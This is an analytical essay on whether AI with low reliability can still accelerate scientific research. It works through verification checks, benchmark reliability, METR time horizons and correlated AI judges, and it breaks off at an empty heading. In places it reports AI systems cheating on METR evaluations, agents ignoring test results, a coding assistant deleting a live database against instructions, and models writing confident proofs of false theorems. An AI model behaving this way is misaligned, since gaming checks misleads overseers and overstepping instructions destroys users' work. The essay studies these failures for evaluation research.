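# Can AI accelerate scientific progress without human-level reliability or broad adoption?

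## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Economists, scientists and AI developers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up science before it is as dependable as a skilled person and before most people use it. Many forecasts assume that it cannot, and that large effects have to wait until AI does ordinary work reliably and firms across the economy have reorganised around it. The rival view is that large effects will come sooner, through research, because AI will help a limited number of people make discoveries that reach everyone else as new drugs, materials and methods.

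The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) quantified the cautious view in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He models the economy as a collection of tasks and adds up the cost savings from using AI on them. By his estimate, AI could affect 20% of US labour tasks, weighted by wages. Firms could profitably use it on 23% of those, and where they did, total costs would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He then lowers this to 0.53% because some of the tasks are hard for AI to learn. In those tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. His corresponding upper bound for the rise in gross domestic product (GDP) is 0.90%. Acemoglu leaves scientific discoveries out of the calculation because he thinks AI is unlikely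 to transform research on a large scale within a decade.

Two years later he stood by his forecast. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his recent essay, he expects firms to automate about 5% of work within a decade. He compares AI with electricity. New York and London had central power stations in 1881, yet in the 1920s only half of factories and homes used electric power. His example of unreliability is the speech-recognition software he has dictated to since 1997. One version was said to be 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every letter. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him as expecting AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years. That is near the top of the range in his paper, where the estimates assume a larger investment response.

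Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the opposite forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to let biology and medicine achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. But his forecast depends on "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He has in mind a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, so his essay does not support the case for an unreliable or specialised tool.

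Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote both forecasts and attribute the gap between them to different views of where AI enters the economy. Acemoglu looks at AI as a substitute for labour in producing goods and services, while the AI developers, and the economist Chad Jones in some of his work, look at the production of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues add that the developers may be too optimistic and that their fundraising benefits from bold timelines. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the channel Acemoglu omits probably has the largest potential. Even without that channel, the estimates depend heavily on their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a very different forecast.

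A more modest claim than Amodei's is that AI will accelerate science even if it makes many mistakes and firms adopt it slowly, provided that people can easily discard the failures and share the successes. Several of the claim's terms need to be defined before it can be tested.

### Language models, agents and Lean

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write prose, computer code or a mathematical argument on request. An agent is a language model given a goal and tools, so that it can search the literature, write and run code, read the output and choose its next step without a person prompting it each time. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes several "AI scientists" that combine language models in this way to generate and test ideas. Science also uses other kinds of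 AI. AlphaFold, which won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, only predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. Translating a statement or proof into such a language is called formalisation. A reader who trusts the checker need not trust the author, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. Checking matters more as the number of claimed proofs grows. Infobae reported, in a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, that the AI company OpenAI published more than 700 papers on 6 October 2026 claiming solutions or advances on 372 mathematical problems.

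### Scientific progress

Scientific progress means growth in the stock of dependable knowledge, including methods and designs, that people can build on or use. The number of papers is a poor measure of it. For example, Undark reports that Carl, an AI scientist built by the company Autoscience Institute, produced four papers with varying amounts of human input, and that reviewers who did not know the author was an AI accepted three of them for a conference. Those three papers raise the publication count, but whether they add to knowledge depends on what they contain and whether anyone can use it.

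Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI makes papers easier to produce, but not knowledge. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* adds that scientists may adopt AI because it helps their careers more than it helps their field, and that AI researchers almost never publish their negative results, so the published record makes the tools look better than they are. The number of papers could therefore rise while progress speeds up, stays the same, or even slows down if good ideas get lost among routine ones.

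A second distinction separates a one-off gain from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard equation from growth theory:

Ȧ = ω × A × S

Here A is the existing stock of knowledge, S the number of scientists, ω their productivity, and Ȧ the new knowledge they add per period. Dividing both sides by A shows that knowledge grows at the rate ω × S. If AI permanently doubled ω and the number of scientists stayed the same, knowledge would grow twice as fast in every later year. By contrast, a cost saving in ordinary production raises the level of output, after which growth continues at its earlier rate.

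The difference is large in practice. An economy that grows by 4% a year instead of 2% is about twice as large after 35 years. A one-time gain of 0.9%, Acemoglu's upper bound for GDP, equals about five months of growth at 2%.

AI could also produce a one-off gain within science itself. If it solved a backlog of problems that happened to suit it and the pace then fell back to normal, knowledge would have jumped, but its growth rate would be the same as before. The same may happen if ideas become harder to find as a field matures, a worry that Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* says was common among researchers only a few years ago. In that case ω drifts downwards, so one improvement in AI produces a temporary acceleration, and a lasting one would need AI to keep improving.

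### Narrow tasks, checks, adoption and transformative impact

A narrow task is a bounded piece of research with a stated goal, such as proving one conjecture or designing one protein that binds to a chosen target. Choosing which disease to study, or deciding that a whole line of work has failed, is not a narrow task. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) lists three conditions under which AI does best: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough data or a way to simulate it. He thinks AI is currently strongest at the design stage of research.

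A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result, such as Lean's proof checker, a program's score on a test, a laboratory measurement or an expert's reading. A check is sound if it never, or almost never, accepts a wrong result. Checks are useful because of the verification gap, the difference between the work needed to find a result and the work needed to check it. Acemoglu's dictation software had almost no verification gap, because nothing marked the wrong words and finding them meant reading everything.

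The success rate is the share of attempts at a task that produce a correct result. Reliability also includes how a system behaves across repeated attempts and under changed conditions. A highly capable system can still be unreliable.

Adoption means use of the AI tool itself. A patient who takes a drug that a chemist found with AI has adopted the drug but may never have used the AI.

Transformative impact means change in the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Agrawal and colleagues use a lower threshold and would call a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational, since even small improvements have been hard to achieve. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses the term only for explosive economic, medical or other technological progress. A claim that AI will be "transformative" may therefore be true by Agrawal and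 colleagues' standard but false by Epoch AI's.

### The argument in six premises

The argument is a chain of premises. Easy checks and expert judgement can substitute for each other, so a shortage of one does no harm if there is enough of the other. The argument needs all of the remaining premises.

1. *With a cheap, sound check, a low success rate raises cost, not error.* If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the check throws out the other ninety-nine, the user pays for a hundred attempts and keeps one correct result. The premise fails if supposedly sound checks let through enough wrong results to swamp the rare correct ones. It also loses its force if further attempts do not help, because the system fails on a hard problem in the same way every time. Amodei supplies some ground for this second worry. He observes that a very small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly,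 make the major discoveries in biology, and Amodei reads that as a sign of skill and not of random search.

2. *Enough important scientific tasks have such checks.* Mathematics is the clearest case. The Transmitter points out that experimental science has no equivalent of formal proof validation, and relies instead on statistical methods, randomised experiments and preregistration, in which researchers commit themselves to an analysis in advance. Researchers do not always use these tools, and preregistration remains rare in neuroscience. To refute the premise one would have to show that the problems that matter most lack a sound check, or have only a slow and expensive one. Drug development is an obvious candidate: Oettl puts clinical trials at more than ten years and about $2 billion per drug.

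3. *Where such checks do not exist, experts can select problems and check answers for less effort than doing the work.* The physicist Steve Hsu, who published a theoretical physics paper whose main idea came from an AI, compares these systems in The Spectator to a brilliant but unreliable colleague, whose errors range from the trivial to the profound. Such a colleague is worth having only if the errors are cheap to find. Measurements of experts' time could refute the premise, if they showed that choosing, directing and checking took as long as the research itself. So could evidence that experts miss the errors. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports studies in which agents made claims without testing them and ignored the results of tests. Fluent writing can hide faults of that sort. Acemoglu sees similar trouble outside research, according to Inc.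 Russia: engineers spend a great deal of time debugging code that AI wrote, and doctors get worse results when they fail to combine its advice with their own expertise.

4. *A few users suffice, because others can use the results.* Once someone has proved a theorem or found a protein's structure, other researchers can build on it without running the AI that helped. The premise would be false if results travelled badly: if companies kept them secret, if nobody understood them well enough to apply them, or if each laboratory needed the tool and the skill to use it before it could benefit. Wide use might also do damage that outweighs the work of the successful few. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* warns that AI could bury novel ideas under incremental papers, and some critics expect it to slow science down.

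5. *Speeding up these tasks speeds up science as a whole.* Noahpinion argues that the supply of trained human brains has been the main limit on research, and that autonomous agents would remove it. Blekhman locates the limits of biomedical research elsewhere. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting patients takes years, and mouse colonies breed at their own pace. The equation above can accommodate either view, depending on what goes into ω. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as the product of four terms, for generating questions, ideas and designs and for testing, so that doubling any one of them doubles the whole. Weak-link models, in which the slowest necessary step limits output, promise much less. The premise fails if projects take about as long as before once AI has finished its part in hours.

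6. *Faster science of this kind would be transformative.* Formal research may simply be too small a source of growth. Epoch AI attributes only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to spending on research and development, and expects the great economic effects of AI to come from automating ordinary work. It concedes that a technology which automated all research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But an AI confined to narrow tasks automates only part of research. The premise would fail if the accelerated fields had little bearing on health or production, or if their discoveries yielded a single modest gain and left the growth rate where it was.

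## What reliability means for a system that does research

Acemoglu's dictation software would have served him well at 99% accuracy if it had underlined each doubtful word. Whether AI needs human-level reliability before it can speed up science similarly depends on whether "reliable" means making few errors or flagging the likely ones.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A reliable system ordinarily means one with a high success rate, and many tests of AI report only that rate. But people also call a system reliable if it gives the same outcome each time they repeat a task, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or if its errors are mild or easy to see. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if two systems each succeed 60% of the time, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails at random.

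In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University developed ways to measure such distinctions. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They treat success rate as a measure of capability and define reliability by four other properties: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm errors cause.

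To measure the consistency of outcomes, the team runs each task several times, takes the share p of runs that succeed, and averages this score over all tasks:

C = (2p − 1)²

A system that fails all five of its runs gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. Four successes in five give 0.36, and an even split gives 0. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that reliably solves the same 60% of tasks to one that has a 60% chance of solving each task, because the fixed pattern is easier to manage.

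A researcher who can reliably check answers may prefer the inconsistent system. Five independent attempts at each task would raise its share of tasks solved from 60% to 99%, while the consistent system would stay at 60% however often it tried. Inconsistency can therefore be an advantage in a system that searches for proofs, even though it is a defect in one that issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that varied output is useful in a brainstorming tool.

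Accurate confidence also has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose a system solves 60 problems out of 100 and reports 60% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user identify the 40 wrong answers. A scientist who can check only ten of 100 candidate results needs discrimination far more than calibration.

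To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach. They keep this figure out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their severity scale does not measure whether anyone would notice the error, which matters greatly in research. A mislabelled control group that yields a plausible result can mislead a laboratory for years, whereas a program that crashes may delay its user by an hour.

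### How far reliability has kept up with capability

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

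Accuracy rose steadily on both sets over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*. A summary on daily.dev gives consistency scores of only 30% to 75%.

Progress was more uneven than the averages suggest. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Most agents coped with failing tools, but some became less accurate when the team rephrased a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

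Neither set of tasks is scientific research, and the team tried only one software setup for each. But GAIA's open-ended questions are closer to research than airline refunds are, and an agent's stated confidence on them is a poor guide to which answers are right. A scientist who wants to discard the wrong answers would need a check from outside the system.

Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between assistance and automation. Moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. According to daily.dev, they also argue that weak reliability helps explain why agents have not yet had the expected economic effects. That fits Acemoglu's forecast for ordinary work, but it leaves open what happens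 in research where results can be checked.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relates an AI agent's success to the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it has an 80% chance. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

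A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would have helped only with the mixed group.

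As of August 2026, the latest model on METR's chart was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR could say only that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. A user who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% must therefore choose tasks at most a quarter as long.

METR finds very similar trends at both reliability levels, so we can also express the gap as a delay. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A fourfold gap is two doublings, which take about 14 months at that pace, or 8 months if horizons now double every four months. Much higher reliability standards would shorten the horizon far more. If Mythos Preview's curve held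 its shape, its 99% horizon would be ten minutes at most. METR publishes no 99% figures, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Even the published values have become unstable. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its test had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Without failures, the data cannot fix the upper end of the curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

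Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and scored attempts to exploit flaws in the test or use forbidden methods. They detected more cheating than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup. This matters outside the benchmark too, because cheating produces wrong results that pass automatic checks.

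The tasks are also easier to judge than most research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they are unrealistic, citing METR's own admission that computers can score all of them automatically and that few punish mistakes. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

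Agents succeed less often in records of real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR's times come from people new to a project, and an expert who knew the project might be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

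### Noticing errors and avoiding them

Research tasks have many steps, and small failure rates accumulate. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If someone, or the system itself, notices every failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). The chance of completing all 20 steps then rises to about 95%.

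The general formula, for n steps with success rate p, when d is the share of failures that someone notices and retries once, is:

P = (p + (1 − p) × d × p)ⁿ

The table applies it to 20 steps.

| Success rate per step | Failures noticed and retried once | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 1% |
| 80% | all | 44% |
| 95% | none | 36% |
| 95% | half | 59% |
| 95% | all | 95% |
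| 97.5% | none | 60% |
| 99.75% | none | 95% |

Catching half of a system's errors and retrying those steps helps about as much as halving the number of errors it makes. If a system errs on one step in twenty, catching every error and retrying once helps as much as cutting its error rate to a twentieth of that. A worker who fails on one step in five but notices every failure and retries once is more likely to finish correctly than one who fails on one step in twenty and notices none of the failures.

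If someone notices every failure, the projects that still don't succeed also stop at a known point, where a person can take over. If nobody notices any failures, 64% of the 20-step projects end in a result that contains an error.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest this is often false. If half of the failures came from steps the system could never do, noticing and retrying failed steps would raise the project's chance of success only from 36% to 59%. The system would still notice the failure and stop, but the project would need a person or a different method to continue.

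Evidence from actual systems is mixed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Agents recover more easily from a failed command than from a wrong assumption that produces no error message.

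### How reliable human research is

"Human-level" can be a loose term, although it suggests a standard that people meet. METR, for example, calculates the human time for most tasks from successful attempts only. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that took experts two hours when they succeeded, and some experts may have failed it.

Published findings offer a broader comparison. The SCORE project (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) tested claims in economics, psychology, political science and related fields. For 164 papers, researchers re-examined the original question with independent evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) judges success in 13 ways, with replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8% and a median of 49.3%. Earlier projects had similar results. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that a team led by Brian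 Nosek replicated the results of 39% of 100 psychology papers, and that fewer than half of the results from 50 cancer-biology experiments were replicated.

A failed replication does not prove the original finding false, because the new study may have been too small or run under different conditions. SCORE also repeated only positive results, and chance makes some of those look stronger than they are. The figures come mostly from the social sciences and are weak evidence about chemistry or physics.

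For mathematics, the evidence is individual cases rather than a comparable rate. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. Referees had missed a flaw in it, which Percy Heawood found 11 years later. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer found a gap before publication, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to close it.

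Science therefore already depends on fallible contributors, whose work other people review, repeat and correct. But a replication rate of about half doesn't measure how often a scientist is right at a first attempt, because researchers drop many ideas before submitting a paper and referees reject some of what remains. AI work should be compared with human work after both have passed the same checks. An AI with a low success rate could match people on that comparison if the checks were strong. If they were as weak as those in SCORE's fields, a large number of AI results would add errors along with discoveries. The errors that weak checks miss also compound. If a project relies on three independent findings, each with a 49% chance of holding up, there is a 12% chance that all three do.

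### Whether human errors are easier to manage

One objection to this comparison is that human errors are familiar and someone is accountable for them. Colleagues know which laboratory is careless and which kinds of analysis tend to go wrong. An author can explain how a mistake arose, and may lose their reputation or job over it. An AI model faces no such consequences, and an agent that changes its answer when someone rewords the question is failing in a way that few human experts would. If thousands of researchers rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing their results will not expose it.

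Familiarity has helped less than the objection assumes. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) explains that SCORE also tested how well people and machines could predict which findings would replicate. *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (2026), published in *Science*, reports that there is no reliable way to tell in advance which findings will fail. Scientists reading one another's papers may therefore know roughly how many results are wrong without knowing which, the same weakness that Rabanser and colleagues found in AI agents on GAIA.

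Tracing a human error can be hard too. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that most results can be reproduced when the data and code are available, but that most papers do not share them. An AI agent's commands and outputs can be recorded in full, and another person can run the task again. METR's evaluators found the cheating in their tests by searching such records with software and reviewing suspicious runs by hand. People can use a record to find where an error entered, but they must decide separately who is responsible for it. That can be the scientist who publishes the result, just as a senior author is responsible for a student's work.

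The objection is strongest where no sound check exists and readers have to decide whom to trust. Unlike a proof checked in Lean, a new interpretation of patchy clinical data needs a trustworthy author, whose record and willingness to answer questions are part of the evidence. Holding someone responsible also offers little protection when an agent acts before anyone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent in a laboratory could similarly use up an irreplaceable tissue sample.

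## How checking can make up for a low success rate

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), the writer Scott Alexander imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half of its hypotheses are false, and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world, because people would only have to test its hypotheses to find the true ones. He guesses that this would still hold if 10% or even 1% of them were true, and he considers 0.1% pretty good.

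Alexander compares Albert Einstein, who proposed the general theory of relativity, with Arthur Eddington, who tested it during a solar eclipse in 1919. Without Eddington, someone else would have tested the theory, so Alexander thinks Einsteins are scarcer and a box that needs two Eddingtons per insight would be very useful. He assumes a large verification gap, meaning that judging an idea is much easier than having an original one. The box would be much less useful if every test were slow or expensive. The table shows how much testing people would need, on average, to find one true hypothesis.

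| Share of hypotheses that are true | If a test takes one minute | If a test takes a year of work | If a test costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 2 years | $2 billion |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 10 years | $10 billion |
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 years | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 17 hours | 1,000 years | $1 trillion |

With one-minute tests, one person could find a theory as important as relativity in a few working days, even at a 0.1% success rate. If each test took a year, a thousand people could finish quickly by working in parallel, but they would have to give up their other research. At $1 billion per test, the 50% box is still a bargain, while the 0.1% box costs $1 trillion per discovery. Alexander's example at 0.1% is a search for cancer cures, which people would test on rats and volunteers. Such tests are expensive; Oettl puts clinical trials at about $2 billion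 per drug. Some cures might be worth a trillion dollars, but few other discoveries would be.

The box is also unrealistic in that every true hypothesis it produces is important. Much of what an AI gets right is trivial or already known, so the success rate that matters for research is the share of outputs that are both correct and worth having.

### The cost of one correct result

Suppose that an attempt costs a, a check costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed. Suppose also that the check is perfect. Every attempt costs a + c whether or not it succeeds, and on average it takes 1/p attempts to get one success. The expected cost of a correct result is therefore:

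Cost = (a + c) / p

In the simplest case of premise 1, an attempt costs $50, a check costs $10 and 2% of attempts succeed. A correct result then takes 50 attempts and costs $3,000 on average. Halving the success rate would double the cost to $6,000, but the user would still get a correct result.

No fixed level of reliability is therefore necessary. A user gains on average whenever p exceeds (a + c) divided by the value of the result. If a result is worth $1 million and each attempt costs $60, including the check, the success rate only has to exceed 0.006%.

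The $3,000 is an average, and an unlucky user will pay more. There is a 36% chance that 50 attempts all fail. Someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success would need to budget for 149 attempts, or about $9,000.

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of an attempt but not the cost of checking it. If each check took $10,000 of an expert's time, a correct result would cost $502,500, because the expert would have to check the 49 failures as well as the one success. Making the attempts free would save only $2,500. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of a discovery approaches c / p, the cost of a check divided by the success rate, so a low success rate matters most where checks are expensive.

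### When a check accepts wrong results

Most checks sometimes accept a wrong result. Let f be the false acceptance rate, and suppose for now that the check never rejects a correct result. Out of all attempts, a share p are correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted results that are correct is then:

Share correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

If an AI makes 10,000 attempts and 2% succeed, it produces 200 correct results and 9,800 wrong ones. A check that accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones lets through 490 wrong results, so only 29% of the accepted results are correct. If the check accepts only 0.1% of the wrong results, about ten get through, and 95% of the accepted results are correct.

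| Success rate | Share correct if f = 5% | Share correct if f = 1% | Share correct if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, among results that pass a check, correct ones outnumber wrong ones only if the check's false acceptance rate is lower than the system's success rate. A check that is good enough for a system with a 50% success rate can be nearly useless for one with a 0.1% success rate.

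The rule applies to ordinary experiments too. Researchers in many fields call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Even if they run every experiment perfectly, about 5% of false hypotheses will pass. If they tested hypotheses from Alexander's box this way, and only 0.1% were true, 98% of those that passed would be false.

Alexander acknowledges that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas, a hundredth that looks good is more likely to have a flaw the reader hasn't noticed. A commenter who had often made the same argument later regretted it. The commenter had undervalued the work a community does in vetting claims, and had come to think that thinkers who lie or manipulate can disrupt other people's thinking for long, damaging periods. Alexander mostly agreed and wished he had added more warnings, but still thought the argument worth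 publishing.

Wrong results that pass the check can easily cost more than the search. If 2% of attempts succeed and the check accepts 5% of wrong results, the user gets about 2.5 wrong results with every correct one. If another laboratory wastes $10,000 on each wrong result, that adds $24,500 per correct result to the $3,000 spent on attempts and checks. If the check accepts only 0.1% of wrong results, the added cost falls to $490.

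Rejecting correct results does less harm than accepting incorrect ones. If a check accepts only 90% of correct results, the cost per correct result rises from $3,000 to $3,333, and the user can keep trying. A strict check that rejects some correct results is therefore usually better for research than a lenient one that accepts them all.

### Why more attempts do not solve the problem

Doubling the number of attempts doubles both the correct results and the wrong ones that pass the check, so the share of passing results that are correct stays the same. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, was an early paper to describe this limit. The researchers had language models write short programs, generating up to 200 solutions for most problems, and used a set of tests as the check. They then ran a longer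 set of hidden tests on the programs that passed.

Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. Even with attempts treated as free, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared when the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, and it was zero when the harm was large enough.

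In practice, extra attempts can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, because problems differ in difficulty. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers classed 58% of problems as easy and 42% as hard. The model solved easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. At these rates, 84% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are correct. A problem whose first program was rejected is probably a hard one, so the share falls to 58% at the second attempt and 42% at the third.

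Stroebl and colleagues tested only programming, using models that are now old. But the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any check that accepts some wrong results. They exempt proof checkers, whose false acceptance rate they treat as zero.

Even a perfect check cannot help with problems the system never solves. If a system with a 2% success rate always solves the same two problems in a hundred, more attempts at the other 98 cost money without solving any of them. GPT-5 showed part of this pattern on METR's tasks, failing some of them every time.

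When the check is imperfect, repeated attempts at a problem the system cannot solve can produce a wrong answer that passes. If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%) and the errors are independent, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one accepted wrong answer. If f is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. The danger is greatest when a researcher asks for a proof of something false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, cites BrokenMath, a set of theorems that researchers altered to make them false. The strongest model in that test still wrote a confident proof about 29% of the time.

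### Why a second check may add little

One remedy is to add a second check. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong results and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong results pass both. At a 2% success rate, the share of accepted results that are correct rises from 29% to 89%. But if half of the wrong results that pass one check also pass the other, 2.5% pass both and the share rises only to 45%. If both checks accept exactly the same wrong results, the share stays at 29%.

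AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models, turn out to share many blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information a panel of k judges contains, he used a standard formula in which r is the average correlation between the judges' errors:

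Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel did no better than its best member.

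Using models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human judges also share errors, but to a lesser extent. Kohli estimates that ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Some of the models were old, and the tasks were simple classifications on which people often disagree, so the exact figures may not apply to judging proofs or experiments.

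Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that when a result must pass a series of checks with shared blind spots, each further check adds less, because the errors that survive the early checks are mostly ones that the later checks also miss. In the paper's example, half of the answers are correct at the start and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between the checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. After ten checks, assuming independence understates the share of wrong answers by a factor of about 3,000.

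If some errors pass every check, adding more of the same checks can raise the share of accepted results that are correct only to a ceiling. Suppose that 1% of a system's wrong results are errors of this kind. At a 2% success rate, at most about 67% of the accepted results can be correct, regardless of the number of checks. A long series of checks can even lower that share if it rejects correct results at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones.

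Han tested his theory only on artificial data, but he cites evidence that shared blind spots are large. In a test of 14 open models, the models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han recommends making checks less alike, for example by using a different kind of evidence, before adding more of them.

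### How often AI judges accept wrong answers

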